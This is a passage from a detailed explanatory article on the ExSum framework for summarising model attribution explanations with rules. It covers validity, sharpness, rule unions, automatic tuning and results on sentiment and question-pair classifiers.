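Widening any rule's range never lowers its validity or raises its sharpness, because the wider range contains everything the narrower one did. The amount of sharpness lost varies, though. Widening the range from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers sharpness before the removal by 10 points and raises validity by 25. Widening it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers sharpness by 20 points for the same gain in validity, because the range then includes the uncovered 0.1 as well as the covered one. Widening it below 0.1 does not raise validity any further.

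The 12.5% in the last row is an effect of the tiny dataset. A range of -1 to 1 excludes no possible value, but removing one value in ten makes the range look slightly sharp. With thousands of different values, the effect would nearly disappear.

### The scores of the "memorable" rule

The same calculation on the film reviews shows how badly the generalisation from "memorable" does. Words with a sentiment score above that of "memorable" make up 1.6% of the corpus, so coverage is 1.6%. *ExSum* reports these scores for two ranges:

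| Predicted range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| -0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The narrow range is very precise but almost always wrong. About 97% of the strongly positive words have values below the one a reader would have seen in that review. The sharpness shows that only 0.2% of all words in the corpus reach 0.479, so the reader happened to see an exceptional value and could not have known this from the single explanation.

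The wide range is usually right, but its validity needs to be compared with its sharpness. A sharpness of 28.6% means that the range would contain the value of a randomly picked word 71.4% of the time. Knowing that a word is strongly positive therefore raises the chance of a value above -0.01 from 71% to 90%. This supports the modest claim that strongly positive words rarely push the prediction noticeably towards "negative". Because the range also includes words with no effect, it doesn't show that strongly positive words push the prediction strongly towards "positive", which is the claim most readers would have in mind.

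Positive words may influence the classifier more than these figures suggest. One factor scales all the attribution values, so a few extreme words can push the rest towards zero, and a value of 0.2 may be high compared with those of other words. The scores do show that 0.479 was the wrong lower limit, and that lowering it to -0.01 removes most of the rule's content.

By subtraction, the two rows also show how the values are spread:

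| Attribution value | Strongly positive words | All words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 0.2% | about 15 |
| -0.01 to 0.479 | 87.3% | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| Below -0.01 | 9.6% | 28.6% | 0.3 |

Because 0.2% is rounded, the ratio in the top row could be anywhere from about 12 to 21. Compared with the corpus as a whole, strongly positive words are far more common among the very highest values and about a third as common among clearly negative values. The middle band is too wide for its ratio to be very informative. Values of 0.3 are probably more typical of positive words than values of 0.01, and a lower limit inside the band would be a better compromise than either of the two in the table. Searching over the parameter would find that limit.

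### Validity and sharpness as a ROC curve

A result in statistics determines exactly which range is best. *ExSum* does not give this result or the bound on sharpness in the last part of this section, but both follow from its definitions.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve describes a test that sorts cases into two groups, such as a blood test for a disease. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of ill people the test flags) against the false positive rate (the share of healthy people it flags) as the cut-off for a positive result varies. A lenient cut-off flags more ill people but also more healthy ones.

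A constant behaviour range can serve as a test of this kind. Someone who sees only a word's attribution value guesses that the word is strongly positive whenever the value lies in the range. Validity is then the true positive rate, the share of strongly positive words whose values lie in the range. One minus sharpness, ignoring the removal, is the share of all words whose values lie in the range. Plotting validity against one minus sharpness gives a curve that runs from 0% on both axes, for an empty range, to 100% on both, for a range of -1 to 1.

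There is one difference from a true ROC curve. The horizontal axis counts all units, including the covered ones, whereas a false positive rate counts only the units outside the rule. A curve with all cases on the horizontal axis is known as a cumulative accuracy profile. If *φ* is the share of uncovered units in the range, the two axes are related by

$$1 - \sigma = \kappa\,\nu + (1 - \kappa)\,\varphi.$$

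The difference is negligible for a rule with low coverage. The wide range for strongly positive words contains 71.4% of all words and 71.1% of the words the rule does not cover.

The standard result about such tests is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives it in this form: among all tests with a false positive rate below some limit, the one with the highest true positive rate compares a likelihood ratio with a threshold. A likelihood ratio divides the probability of an observation in one group by its probability in the other. The same argument works with all units as the comparison group. Let *f<sub>a</sub>*(*v*) be the density of the value *v* among covered units, that is, how thickly their values cluster around *v*, and let *f*(*v*) be its density among all units. The best constant range then has the form

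$$B_t = \Big\{\, v : \frac{f_a(v)}{f(v)} > t \,\Big\}$$

for some threshold *t*. No other constant range with the same sharpness has a higher validity.

This is because adding a thin slice of the scale to the range raises validity by the share of covered units that fall in the slice and lowers sharpness by the share of all units that do. The density ratio is therefore the validity gained per unit of sharpness lost. The author should add slices in order of their ratio, highest first, and stop when the ratio falls to the lowest acceptable value. In the worked case with ten values, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 each have a ratio of 25% to 10%, or 2.5. The value 0.1 has a ratio of 25% to 20%, or 1.25, because one of the two units with that value is outside the rule. The remaining values have a ratio of zero and do not belong in any sensible range.

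The slope of the curve has the same meaning. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that the slope of a ROC curve at a cut-off equals the likelihood ratio there, and that the best cut-off lies where the slope matches a ratio set by how serious each kind of error is and how common each group is. Someone writing a rule has to make a comparable choice. If they value a point of validity and a point of sharpness equally, they should include exactly the values with a ratio above 1, which are those more common among covered units than in general. Someone who values validity more will accept a lower ratio and a wider range.

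The choice of range depends on the distribution of all attribution values as well as the density among covered units. A natural way to choose a range is to find the shortest interval that contains, say, 90% of the covered values. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) discusses the general form of this problem, which is to find the smallest set that holds a given share of a distribution. When size means length or volume, that set is the region where the density is highest. For sharpness, size means the share of all attribution values that fall in the range, so the answer can be quite different.

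Suppose half of a rule's values lie between 0 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.1 and 0.3. Among all units, 50% of values lie in the first interval and 10% in the second. An author who accepts a validity of 50% and wants the shortest range would choose 0 to 0.1, which has a sharpness of 50%. The range from 0.1 to 0.3 is twice as long and has the same validity, but its sharpness is 90%. Predicting values near zero tells a reader little because they are so common among all units.

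The best range may also have gaps. If the ratio rises steadily with the attribution value, as the three broad bands for strongly positive words suggest, the best range has a single lower limit, but the ratio need not rise steadily. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (2018) makes this point for ordinary classifiers, where people usually apply one cut-off to a score even though a test based on the likelihood ratio would do better. For a word like "very", with extreme values in both directions, the ratio would be high at both ends and low in the middle, so the best range would be two intervals, such as -1 to -0.9 and 0.9 to 1.

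*Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) adds that the curve traced by the best tests is concave, meaning it gets flatter from left to right, while the curve of a poorer family of tests may not be. A rule's author can use this as a rough check. If moving a single limit outwards first gains little validity and then suddenly gains a lot for the same loss of sharpness, the range has taken in poor values before reaching good ones, and leaving out the poor values would improve the rule.

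All this assumes that the two densities are known. In a sample with 80 covered words, the ratio in a thin slice may depend on one or two words, so a range built from many such slices would fit noise in the sample. The usual remedy in the statistical literature, as in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, is to allow only ranges from a limited collection. Restricting a rule to one or two intervals does this and also keeps the rule readable.

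### Why a broad rule cannot be both valid and sharp

*ExSum* notes that high coverage tends to conflict with the other two scores because a larger set of units is usually more diverse. There is also a strict limit for constant ranges, no matter how uniform the units are.

The units in the behaviour range include at least the covered units that the rule is right about. Their share of all units is coverage times validity. A random attribution value therefore falls in the range with a probability of at least *κν*, and since sharpness is one minus that probability,

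$$\sigma \le 1 - \kappa\,\nu.$$

The derivation works only if the range is constant and the attribution values are continuous. A constant range ensures that every covered unit is compared with the same set, and continuous values ensure that removing a single value from the range makes no difference.

For narrow rules the limit hardly matters. Strongly positive words make up 1.6% of the corpus, so a rule that is right about 90.4% of them could have a sharpness of up to 98.6%. The actual 28.6% is far below this, and the blame lies with the range, which lets in a great many other words. For broad rules the limit is severe:

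| Coverage | Highest possible sharpness at 90% validity |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 100% | 10% |

A constant rule that applies to every unit covers the whole dataset, so its validity is the probability that a random value lies in its range. Its validity and sharpness therefore add up to 100%, whichever range is chosen.

A low sharpness score can therefore mean either that the units have scattered values or that there are a lot of them. Suppose that stop words make up half of a corpus and all have values between -0.01 and 0.01. The model treats them very consistently, and a reader who knows the rule can predict the values for half of the corpus almost exactly. The rule's sharpness still cannot exceed 50%, because at least half of the words in the corpus have values in that range. It would be a mistake to compare this score with the 99.8% of the narrow "memorable"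 rule.

A more informative measure is how close a rule comes to its own limit. Coverage times validity, divided by one minus sharpness, gives the share of units in the range that belong to the rule's group. This share is 100% when the rule reaches its limit, which happens when no other units have values in the range. For strongly positive words, the share is about 25% with the range from 0.479 to 1, subject to the same rounding as before, and 2% with the range from -0.01 to 1. The 2% is barely above the 1.6% expected from drawing words at random.

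In the worked case with ten values, coverage is 40% and validity is 75%, so the limit is 70%. The rule's sharpness is exactly 70% before the removal, because only covered units have values of 0.2 or more. After the removal it is 77.5%, above the limit, because each of the ten values has its own probability. Sharpness can exceed the limit by more when an explainer returns many exact zeros. For example, a rule that predicts exactly zero for half of all units and is always right has a sharpness of 100%, although the formula gives a limit of 50%.

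The limit does not apply to ranges that vary between units either. The rule for matching words could cover every word in a dataset and still be both valid and sharp if partners had nearly equal values that differed widely from one pair to the next, because each range would be narrow and contain few of the other values. The same margin reduces sharpness more where values are crowded together. For example, a range of 0.1 on either side of a partner's value contains many more units when that value is near zero than when it is 0.6.

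With constant ranges, several rules can get around the limit. Ten rules that each cover a different tenth of the units with a validity of 90% can each have a sharpness of up to 91%, compared with 10% for one rule that covers everything. This requires the ten groups to have attribution values in separate parts of the scale. If all the groups have the same distribution of values, each rule with a validity of 90% has a sharpness of 10%, the same as the single rule.

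## Combining rules and tuning them on data

One rule describes one aspect of a model's behaviour, so a summary of the whole model needs several. The rule for words more positive than "memorable" covers only 1.6% of the words in the film reviews. Adding rules increases coverage, but eventually two of them will cover the same unit and predict different values for it. For example, "not" is a negation word, and its part of speech also makes it a stop word. If one rule predicts clearly negative values for negation words and another predicts values near zero for stop words, the author has to decide which prediction to use for "not".

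*ExSum* settles such conflicts by combining rules into a **rule union**, which sets the range for any unit that several rules cover. Rules can combine by precedence or by intersection. A union has its own coverage, validity and sharpness, defined as for a single rule.

### Precedence

In **precedence composition**, one rule outranks another. If *r* = ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ outranks *r'* = ⟨*a'*, *b'*⟩, the union *r* > *r'* consists of the functions

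$$a^*(u) = \max\{a(u),\ a'(u)\},$$

$$b^*(u) = \begin{cases} b(u), & \text{where } r \text{ applies},\\ b'(u), & \text{where only } r' \text{ applies}.\end{cases}$$

The union covers every unit that at least one of the rules covers. Where both apply, only the higher rule's range counts.

To treat positive adjectives separately from other positive words, an author can write a rule that tests both the part of speech and the sentiment score, and rank it above the existing rule for positive words. The existing rule then applies only to positive words that are not adjectives, and its condition doesn't need to change.

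The original rule's scores may change, though, when a new rule takes over some of its words. For example, if it covers ten positive words of equal weight, four of them adjectives, and is right about all four adjectives and five of the other six words, its validity is 90%. Once the new rule takes over the adjectives, the original rule is right about five words out of six, or 83%. An author aiming for 90% then has to widen the original rule's range.

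The order of the rules matters most when one class lies almost entirely inside another. The negation words "not", "n't", "no" and "nothing" usually belong to parts of speech that Zhou and colleagues count as stop words. If the stop-word rule ranked higher, the negation rule would have hardly any units left, so the narrower rule normally has to rank higher.

With a longer ranking, each unit belongs to the highest rule that covers it. Let *κ<sub>i</sub>* be the share of all units that belong to rule *i* in this sense, and *ν<sub>i</sub>* the rule's validity on those units. It follows from the definitions that

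$$\kappa^* = \sum_i \kappa_i, \qquad \nu^* = \frac{\sum_i \kappa_i\,\nu_i}{\sum_i \kappa_i}.$$

The union's sharpness is the same kind of weighted average, so broad rules dominate both scores. Stop words make up 47.5% of the film reviews and negation words 1.2%. A gain of ten percentage points in validity among stop words therefore raises the union's validity by 4.75 points, while the same gain among negation words raises it by only 0.12 points. Because a union can score well overall while being badly wrong about a small but important class, the scores of the individual rules are worth reading too.

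### Intersection

**Intersection composition**, written *r* & *r'*, treats the two rules equally. It has the same coverage as precedence, but a unit that both rules cover must satisfy both ranges:

$$b^*(u) = \begin{cases} b(u) \cap b'(u), & \text{where both rules apply},\\ b(u), & \text{where only } r \text{ applies},\\ b'(u), & \text{where only } r' \text{ applies}.\end{cases}$$

In the example from *ExSum*, the attribution range is -0.4 to 0.4 for verbs and 0.3 to 1 for strongly positive words. A strongly positive verb therefore gets the overlap, 0.3 to 0.4. Taking the overlap suits cases where each property of a word separately limits the attribution value.

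Intersection can only narrow a range, so the combination is wrong wherever either rule is wrong. If each rule is right about 90% of the units they share, the combination's validity on those units is between 80% and 90%. With five such rules, it could fall to 50%. The ranges may also not overlap. If the range for strongly positive words began at 0.5, no value could satisfy both that rule and the one for verbs. The union would then be wrong about every strongly positive verb, but its sharpness on those verbs would be 100%, because an empty range excludes everything. This might barely affect the overall scores. If such verbs make up 0.5% of the covered units, a drop in validity from 90% to zero on them lowers the union's overall validity by only 0.45 points.

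Intersection also fails when two properties together produce a value that neither produces alone. For example, "good" after "not" may have a slightly negative value even if positive words generally have values above 0.3, and no intersection with that range can contain a negative number. Under precedence, the author can write a rule for positive words that follow a negation, rank it first and give it any range that fits.

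Precedence can reproduce every intersection if the rule writer adds a top-ranking rule for units that meet both conditions and gives it the shared part of the two ranges. Intersection makes these extra rules unnecessary. Without it, two overlapping properties need one extra rule, but five can need as many as 26, one for every combination of two or more properties. Zhou and colleagues found no situation in their two case studies in which intersection was preferable. Both studies concerned short texts and used about ten rules each, so they provide little evidence about data in which many properties overlap.

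### Nested unions and catch-all rules

Since a union consists of a condition and a behaviour function, just as a rule does, it can itself be part of a larger union. *ExSum* gives this example:

$$r^* = (r_3 > r_1)\ \&\ \big((r_4\ \&\ r_2) > r_5\big).$$

Suppose a unit meets the conditions of rules 1, 2 and 5. In the left-hand part, rule 3 does not apply, so rule 1 supplies the range. In the right-hand part, rule 2 outranks rule 5, so rule 2 supplies the range. The final range is the overlap between these two ranges. A unit that meets only the condition of rule 5 has that rule's range.

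An author usually puts a **catch-all rule** at the bottom of the ranking. Its condition is *a*(*u*) = 1 for every unit, so it applies wherever no other rule does and brings the union's coverage to 100%. It must be combined with the other rules by precedence, because an intersection would also impose its range on their units.

Zhou and colleagues want high coverage because features outside every rule may still have a large effect on the prediction. A catch-all rule guarantees that coverage, but it need not explain much. In the question-pair union, the catch-all rule for pairs predicted to be equivalent has a sharpness of only 5.7%. Its range would contain about 94% of all attribution values, so it barely narrows down the effect of the words it covers.

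### Writing a union step by step

The author starts with an empty union, so every unit is uncovered, and looks for a pattern that many uncovered units share. The author then writes a condition and a range for that pattern, sets any parameters, such as the sentiment threshold, and looks at the units the new rule gets wrong. Depending on the scores, the author may split the rule, merge it with another or change the ranking. The author repeats this until there are no more patterns to find in the uncovered units, and adds a catch-all rule if any units are still uncovered.

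Zhou and colleagues built a graphical interface for this work. It marks which words in the texts the rules cover and which predictions are right, and it can filter for uncovered or wrongly predicted units. Clicking on a sentence opens a table with the descriptors and attribution value of each word. According to the *ExSum Package Documentation*, another view picks out single words and draws the predicted range as a coloured band on a scale from -1 to 1. A green dot marks a value inside the range, and a red dot marks a value outside it. If most of the red dots lie just below the band, its lower limit is probably too high. If they are scattered along the whole scale, moving a limit will not help much, and the rule may need another condition. A button hides the correct predictions.

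Some candidate rules are discarded during tuning. For the question pairs, Zhou and colleagues wrote rules for non-matching words, which appear in only one of the two questions, unlike matching words such as "travel". They found a usable range for cases where the model predicted that the questions differed. When the model predicted that the questions were equivalent, no range reached even 10% sharpness at 90% validity, so they discarded that rule and left those words to rules lower in the ranking.

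To show what a rule contributes, the interface lets the author select it and compare the union's scores with and without it. If the union has a catch-all rule, removing another rule leaves coverage at 100%, because the removed rule's units pass to rules further down. The difference then appears in validity and sharpness, and it will often be small. For example, a rule that holds 3% of the units and raises their sharpness from 30% to 80% adds only 1.5 points to the union's sharpness.

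This comparison can misjudge a rule's value because it removes only one rule at a time. If two rules are near-duplicates, removing either one changes little because the other takes over its units, so a small change doesn't show that both are useless. The comparison can also overstate a rule's value, because the removed rule's units pass to rules that the author tuned for different units. Retuning those rules might recover part of the loss.

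### How the automatic tuner works

Finding good parameter values by hand is tedious, so the software includes a tool called AutoTune. The author chooses one parameter and sets a target, for example a validity of at least 90% for the selected rule. For a parameter of the condition, the target can be for validity, sharpness or coverage. For a parameter of the predicted range, it can only be for validity or sharpness, because the range doesn't affect which units the rule covers.

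The author also enters a start value, a stop value and a precision. **Linear search** uses the precision as a step size. To tune the lower limit of a range with a start of 0, a stop of -1 and a precision of 0.01, it tries 0, -0.01, -0.02 and so on, and stops at the first value that meets the target. Of the values it tries, this is the closest to the start that works, but finding it can take up to 101 trials. The start should be a value that fails, because if 0 already meets the target, the search returns 0 at once, even though a narrower range with a lower limit of 0.1 might also have met it.

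**Binary search** is faster. It requires a stop value that meets the target, and it repeatedly halves the interval between start and stop:

1. Test the midpoint of the interval.
2. If the midpoint meets the target, keep the half between the start side and the midpoint.
3. If it does not, keep the half between the midpoint and the stop side.
4. Finish when the interval is shorter than the precision.

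An interval of length 1 shrinks below 0.01 after seven halvings. The method works if the score never falls from start to stop. Validity meets this condition when the author moves one limit of a range outwards.

Thresholds in conditions are less well behaved, because moving them changes the set of covered units. Suppose the author wants a validity of at least 90% for a rule about positive words and tunes the sentiment threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 with a precision of 0.05. The validity at each threshold, with invented numbers, is:

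| Sentiment threshold | Validity | Meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 84% | no |
| 0.55 | 87% | no |
| 0.60 | 91% | yes |
| 0.65 | 89% | no |
| 0.70 | 88% | no |
| 0.75 | 89% | no |
| 0.80 | 91% | yes |
| 0.85 | 93% | yes |
| 0.90 | 94% | yes |

Linear search tries 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 and stops at 0.60. Binary search tests 0.70 first, which fails, so it keeps the interval from 0.70 to 0.90 and never tests 0.60. It then tests 0.80, which passes, and 0.75, which fails. If the next midpoint, 0.775, also fails, the interval is short enough and the search ends at 0.80. Both thresholds meet the target, but the rule with a threshold of 0.80 leaves out words that score between 0.60 and 0.80. The *ExSum Package Documentation* warns of this behaviour. Missing the nearest solution is not always a loss, because a single passing value between failing neighbours may be an accident of the sample,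 whereas the thresholds from 0.80 upwards all pass.

The tuner changes one parameter at a time, so the result can depend on the order of the changes. If an author reduces a range's lower limit until validity reaches 90%, the upper limit never moves, even if raising it slightly would have gained as much validity with less loss of sharpness.

The target itself may also be a poor guide. For negation words in the film reviews, Zhou settled on a range of -1 to 0.002, with a validity of 89.5% and a sharpness of 65.1%. Reaching 90% validity would have meant raising the upper limit to 0.1, which cut sharpness to 11%. By subtraction, about 54% of all words have values between 0.002 and 0.1. That is too much sharpness to lose for half a point of validity, and Zhou left the rule just below its target. Tuning only for 90% validity would have raised the limit anyway.

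### Construction and evaluation data

An author who adjusts rules until they fit a set of reviews cannot use those reviews to show that the rules are right. Zhou and colleagues therefore split each dataset into a **construction set**, which they used to write and tune the rules, and an **evaluation set**, which they used only to measure the scores. They used 300 film-review sentences for construction and 1,910 for evaluation, and 500 question pairs for construction and about 40,000 for evaluation.

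Overfitting appears as a drop in validity from the construction set to the evaluation set. The hand-written unions show little of it, in contrast to lists with a separate rule for every word:

| Rules | Number of rules | Validity, construction | Validity, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, hand-written | 9 | 90.7% | 89.4% |
| Film reviews, one per word | over 500 | 100% | 78% |
| Question pairs, hand-written | 11 | 90.3% | 90.0% |
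| Question pairs, one per word | over 2,000 | 90.8% | 84.4% |

The film-review word list is perfect on its own data because each word's range runs from the lowest to the highest value seen for that word, with a margin of 0.03 on either side. Many words occurred only once, so their ranges are that one value plus or minus 0.03. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this list, which came from 30 randomly chosen reviews (78% is the average over five such samples), while the hand-written rules drew on 300. For the question pairs, both approaches used the same 500 examples, and the word list still lost more than six points.

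Coverage can also drop. The word list for the question pairs covers every word in the construction set but only 82.3% in the evaluation set, where new words appear. Sharpness is a poor warning sign because it depends mainly on how wide the ranges are and hardly at all on whether they are right. For that word list, it was 29.4% on both sets.

Even the hand-written film-review union fell from just above its 90% target to just below it. Some decline is expected because the tuner stops at a value that barely passes on the construction set, and that value may pass partly by luck. An author who needs 90% on new data could aim for about 92% during construction.

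Rules with very low coverage deserve particular caution. One rule for the question pairs, which covers negation words in pairs predicted to be equivalent, has a coverage of 0.1%. In a construction set of 500 pairs, this equals the weight of half a pair, so the rule's validity of 95.7% is based on very few words.

The evaluation set gives an unbiased estimate only while it is kept out of building the rules. If the author revises the rules after a disappointing score on it and measures again, the evaluation set has become part of the construction data. Both sets also come from the same source, so a good result on film reviews does not show that the rules would hold for restaurant reviews.

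### The labour and the case for human authors

Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours on each rule union, with the help of the interface and tuner. They designed the framework, so a newcomer would probably need longer. Changing the model or explainer adds more work, because the attribution values change and whoever wrote the rules has to check every range again.

The definitions allow any number of classes and, with small changes, models that predict a number, but the *ExSum Package Documentation* describes a tool for binary text classification only. Each text has a true label of 0 or 1 and a predicted probability between 0 and 1. Anyone who wants to apply such rules to images, tables or a model with ten classes has to write the code for it. The package's PyPI page, *Explanation Summary (ExSum)*, lists version 1.0.0.

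In *ExSum*, Zhou and colleagues argue that the human effort is necessary because the alternative, generalising from a handful of explanations, gives unreliable results. Zewe reports their other reason, which is that people must be able to understand the explanations, so some human involvement is crucial.

Neither reason means that a person must write the rules. Quick generalisation is unreliable, which is a reason to test rules on a large dataset, but a program can do the testing. If people need to understand the result, someone has to read the rules and judge whether a class such as "strongly negative adjectives" makes sense, but a program could suggest the rules. The long word lists do show that automation can produce rules nobody can use, but they come from a very crude kind of automation that doesn't try to group similar words. Zhou and colleagues themselves name methods that propose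 candidate rules as a way to reduce the work.

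## Results on a sentiment model and a paraphrase model

Zhou and colleagues wrote their two rule unions in 2022 for classifiers of a kind that was standard at the time. Each classifier was a general language model that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples of a single task. RoBERTa was fine-tuned to sort sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, into positive and negative, and reached an accuracy of 95.6%. BERT was fine-tuned to decide whether two questions from QQP, a collection of question pairs from the website Quora, have the same meaning, and reached 90.7%. The attribution values came from SHAP for the film reviews and from LIME for the question pairs. Because the two unions differ in task, model and explainer, comparing them cannot separate the effects of these three factors.

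Both fine-tuned models are public, and the *ExSum Package Documentation* explains how to download and run both unions, so repeating the work would take little effort. But searches of the research literature up to October 2026 found no replication and no ExSum rules for a larger model, so the results come from one team and two models.

### A test of informal generalisation

Zhou and colleagues first measured how well people could do by generalising from a few explanations, using three procedures in place of human readers. Each procedure turned a sample of 1, 10 or 30 explained reviews into rules, which the researchers scored on the evaluation set. Thirty explanations are already a lot for one person to study. The reviews were either sampled at random, five times, or chosen by submodular pick, LIME's procedure for finding a varied set.

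The belief-guided procedure imitates a reader who has expectations and adjusts them. For positive words, the reader expects a more positive word to have a higher attribution value. The procedure averages the sentiment scores and the attribution values of the positive words in the sample, then predicts that any word with an above-average sentiment score also has an above-average attribution value. For stop words, it starts from an expected range of -0.05 to 0.05 and averages this with the range in the sample.

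Quantile-fitting collects the values of the positive words or stop words in the sample and predicts a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, without using any expectations. The word-level procedure makes a separate rule for each word in the sample, so a value of 0.5 for "brilliant" in one review and 0.8 for "fantastic" in another produce no rule for other words of praise.

A single number that combines validity and sharpness makes the rules easier to compare. The gain over chance is validity minus the probability that a random word's value falls in the range:

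$$g = \nu - (1 - \sigma).$$

This gain is calculated from the published scores and is not one of ExSum's own measures. It is zero for a single constant range that applies to every word. The table gives the average validity and sharpness for random samples in per cent, and the gain at 30 reviews in percentage points.

| Procedure and words covered | 1 review | 10 reviews | 30 reviews | Gain at 30 |
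|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-guided, positive words | 63 / 57 | 71 / 52 | 66 / 56 | 22 |
| Belief-guided, stop words | 58 / 53 | 56 / 56 | 57 / 55 | 12 |
| Quantile-fitting, positive words | 45 / 56 | 75 / 32 | 82 / 26 | 8 |
| Quantile-fitting, stop words | 73 / 33 | 84 / 25 | 86 / 24 | 10 |
| Word-level, words seen | 41 / 68 | 68 / 48 | 78 / 39 | 17 |

With a single review, a rule's validity depends heavily on which review is used. The quantile-fitted range for positive words had an average validity of 45% over the five draws, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so one reader might find a range that is right for most positive words and another a range that is right for hardly any. With ten reviews, only the quantile-fitted rule for stop words from random samples passed 80% validity. With 30 reviews, no rule reached 90%.

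Quantile-fitting is meant to include 90% of the values, leaving out 5% at each end, but a small sample rarely contains the extreme values that the range needs to include. Its gain is low because the range stops at the 95th percentile and so excludes the highest attribution values, which best distinguish positive words from other words. A range with only a lower limit would keep them.

Judging by the gains, the belief that more positive words have higher values was partly right, although Zhou and colleagues conclude from the low validity of the belief-guided rules that the beliefs were "quite incorrect". At 30 reviews, 66% of the more positive words had values in the predicted range, compared with about 44% of all words. The mistake was to expect nearly all of the more positive words to have higher values. The procedure is also partly responsible for the low validity, because a range that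 starts at the average value of the sample's positive words can easily leave out half of those words.

Submodular pick selects reviews with varied vocabulary, so the word-level rules from 30 reviews covered 57% of the evaluation set, compared with 51% for random samples. But their validity was lower, at 73% compared with 78%, and the rules for stop words also did worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the common words, which a varied sample under-represents. A set of reviews that helps people choose between two classifiers is therefore not necessarily good for estimating how one classifier treats common words such as "the".

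The word-level rules had the highest gain among the procedures that cover more than one class of words. But at 30 reviews there were more than 500 rules, and words with similar meanings had very different ranges. Zhou and colleagues thought such a list was almost impossible to understand.

### Nine rules for film reviews

For the hand-written union, Zhou and colleagues aimed for 90% validity and then made each range as sharp as they could. The last column is again calculated from the two columns before it.

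| Rule | Predicted range | Coverage (%) | Validity (%) | Sharpness (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | -1 to 0.002 | 1.2 | 89.5 | 65.1 | 54.6 |
| Strongly negative adjectives | -1 to -0.06 | 3.2 | 91.6 | 83.5 | 75.1 |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1 | 91.9 | 40.0 | 31.9 |
| Other strongly negative words | -1 to -0.01 | 1.2 | 89.9 | 71.4 | 61.3 |
| Names of people | -0.06 to 0.1 | 2.4 | 90.9 | 28.4 | 19.3 |
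| Stop words | -0.07 to 0.12 on average | 47.5 | 90.8 | 23.5 | 14.3 |
| Zero-sentiment words | -0.15 to 0.15 | 17.1 | 90.0 | 15.6 | 5.6 |
| Weakly positive words | -0.11 to 1 | 15.4 | 91.2 | 11.3 | 2.5 |
| Weakly negative words | -1 to 0.05 | 5.7 | 91.7 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Union, construction set | | 100 | 90.7 | 26.1 | 16.8 |
| Union, evaluation set | | 100 | 89.4 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

The published figures are not entirely consistent. *ExSum* gives slightly different scores in its text for three of the rules, such as a sharpness of 84.2% instead of 83.5% for strongly negative adjectives. The rules' coverages add up to 98.8%, although together the rules cover every word. Their average sharpness, weighted by coverage, is 24.7% rather than 26.1%. A difference of one or two percentage points between rules therefore means little.

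The union is correct for nine words in ten, but a random word's value would fall in its ranges about 74% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this "only a crude understanding". The gain over this baseline is also very uneven. The three rules that gain more than 50 percentage points carry only 5.6% of the weight, and all three concern negative or negating words. Stop words, zero-sentiment words and weakly positive words carry 80% of the weight, with an average gain of about ten points.

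Stop words make up almost half of the corpus, so a constant range for them with a validity of 90.8% could gain at most about 48 points in sharpness. This limit does not strictly apply to the rule, which varies its range from word to word, but it shows that the 14.3 points for stop words should not be compared directly with the 75.1 for strongly negative adjectives. The same limit for weakly positive words is about 77 points, so it does not explain their low score.

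The hand-written rules do better than the informal procedures, but by varying amounts. The rule for strongly positive words gains 31.9 points, compared with 22 for the belief-guided version, although it covers about half as many words because it sets a higher sentiment threshold. For stop words, where the two versions cover the same class, the gain rises only from 12 to 14.3. The single rules also appear to have been scored on the construction set, which the authors had used to tune them, while the informal rules were tested on new reviews.

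On the evaluation set, the hand-written union gains 15.6 points, about as much as the 17 points that the 500 word-level rules gained from 30 reviews. Its advantages are that it covers every word rather than half of them and that a person can read it.

### Positive and negative words

The ranges for strongly positive words and for strongly negative words other than adjectives are mirror images, and their validity is nearly equal, but the gain for the negative words is almost twice as large because fewer words have negative values to begin with. Subtracting gain from validity shows that about 60% of all words in the reviews have a value of at least 0.01, while only 28.6% have a value of -0.01 or lower. Learning that a word is strongly positive therefore raises the chance of a value in the positive range from 60% to 92%, while learning that a word is strongly negative raises the chance of a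 value in the negative range from 29% to 90%.

Zewe reports that this result surprised the researchers. *ExSum* interprets it to mean that the model takes a negative word as stronger evidence for a negative prediction than a positive word for a positive one. Zhou suggested to Zewe that reviewers may try to be polite when they criticise a film. If so, openly negative words would be rarer than positive ones and therefore more informative. The three rules for negative words cover 10.1% of the weight and the two for positive words cover 20.5%, which fits this idea. But the authors chose the thresholds that separate these classes from the zero-sentiment words, so the difference is weak evidence.

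The scores compare the values of one class with those of the whole corpus, so another possible explanation is that strongly positive words stand out less because many ordinary words also push towards "positive". Comparing the typical size of the values in the two classes would help to decide between the explanations, but coverage, validity and sharpness do not measure this.

The most predictive rule for this model's attribution values covers strongly negative adjectives, such as "dumb" or "dull". About 92% of them have a value of -0.06 or lower, compared with 16.5% of all words.

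Weak sentiment is much less useful. To reach 90% validity, the range for weakly positive words had to extend down to -0.11. About 9% of these words fall below that value, compared with 11% of all words, so knowing that a word is mildly positive tells a reader almost nothing about its attribution value. Zhou and colleagues note that weakly positive and weakly negative words often contribute in the direction opposite to their meaning, and they found no further pattern that predicts when this happens. Weakly negative words are again easier to predict, with a gain of 23.1 points.

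Zhou and colleagues found that negation words almost always have negative values, whatever the review's label and whatever the sentiment of the word they modify. This might surprise a reader, because the "not" in "not bad" turns criticism into faint praise. Based on the rule's validity, about one in ten cases are exceptions, which may include phrases like "not bad".

### Names, stop words and neutral words

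Zhou and colleagues revised their rule about people's names during tuning. They first wrote that these names have positive values, after noticing this for several actors and directors in some explanations. On the construction set, they found that "small" described the values better than "positive", and they changed the range to -0.06 to 0.1. They kept the original heading, "Person names have positive saliency", so the rule's name does not accurately describe its range.

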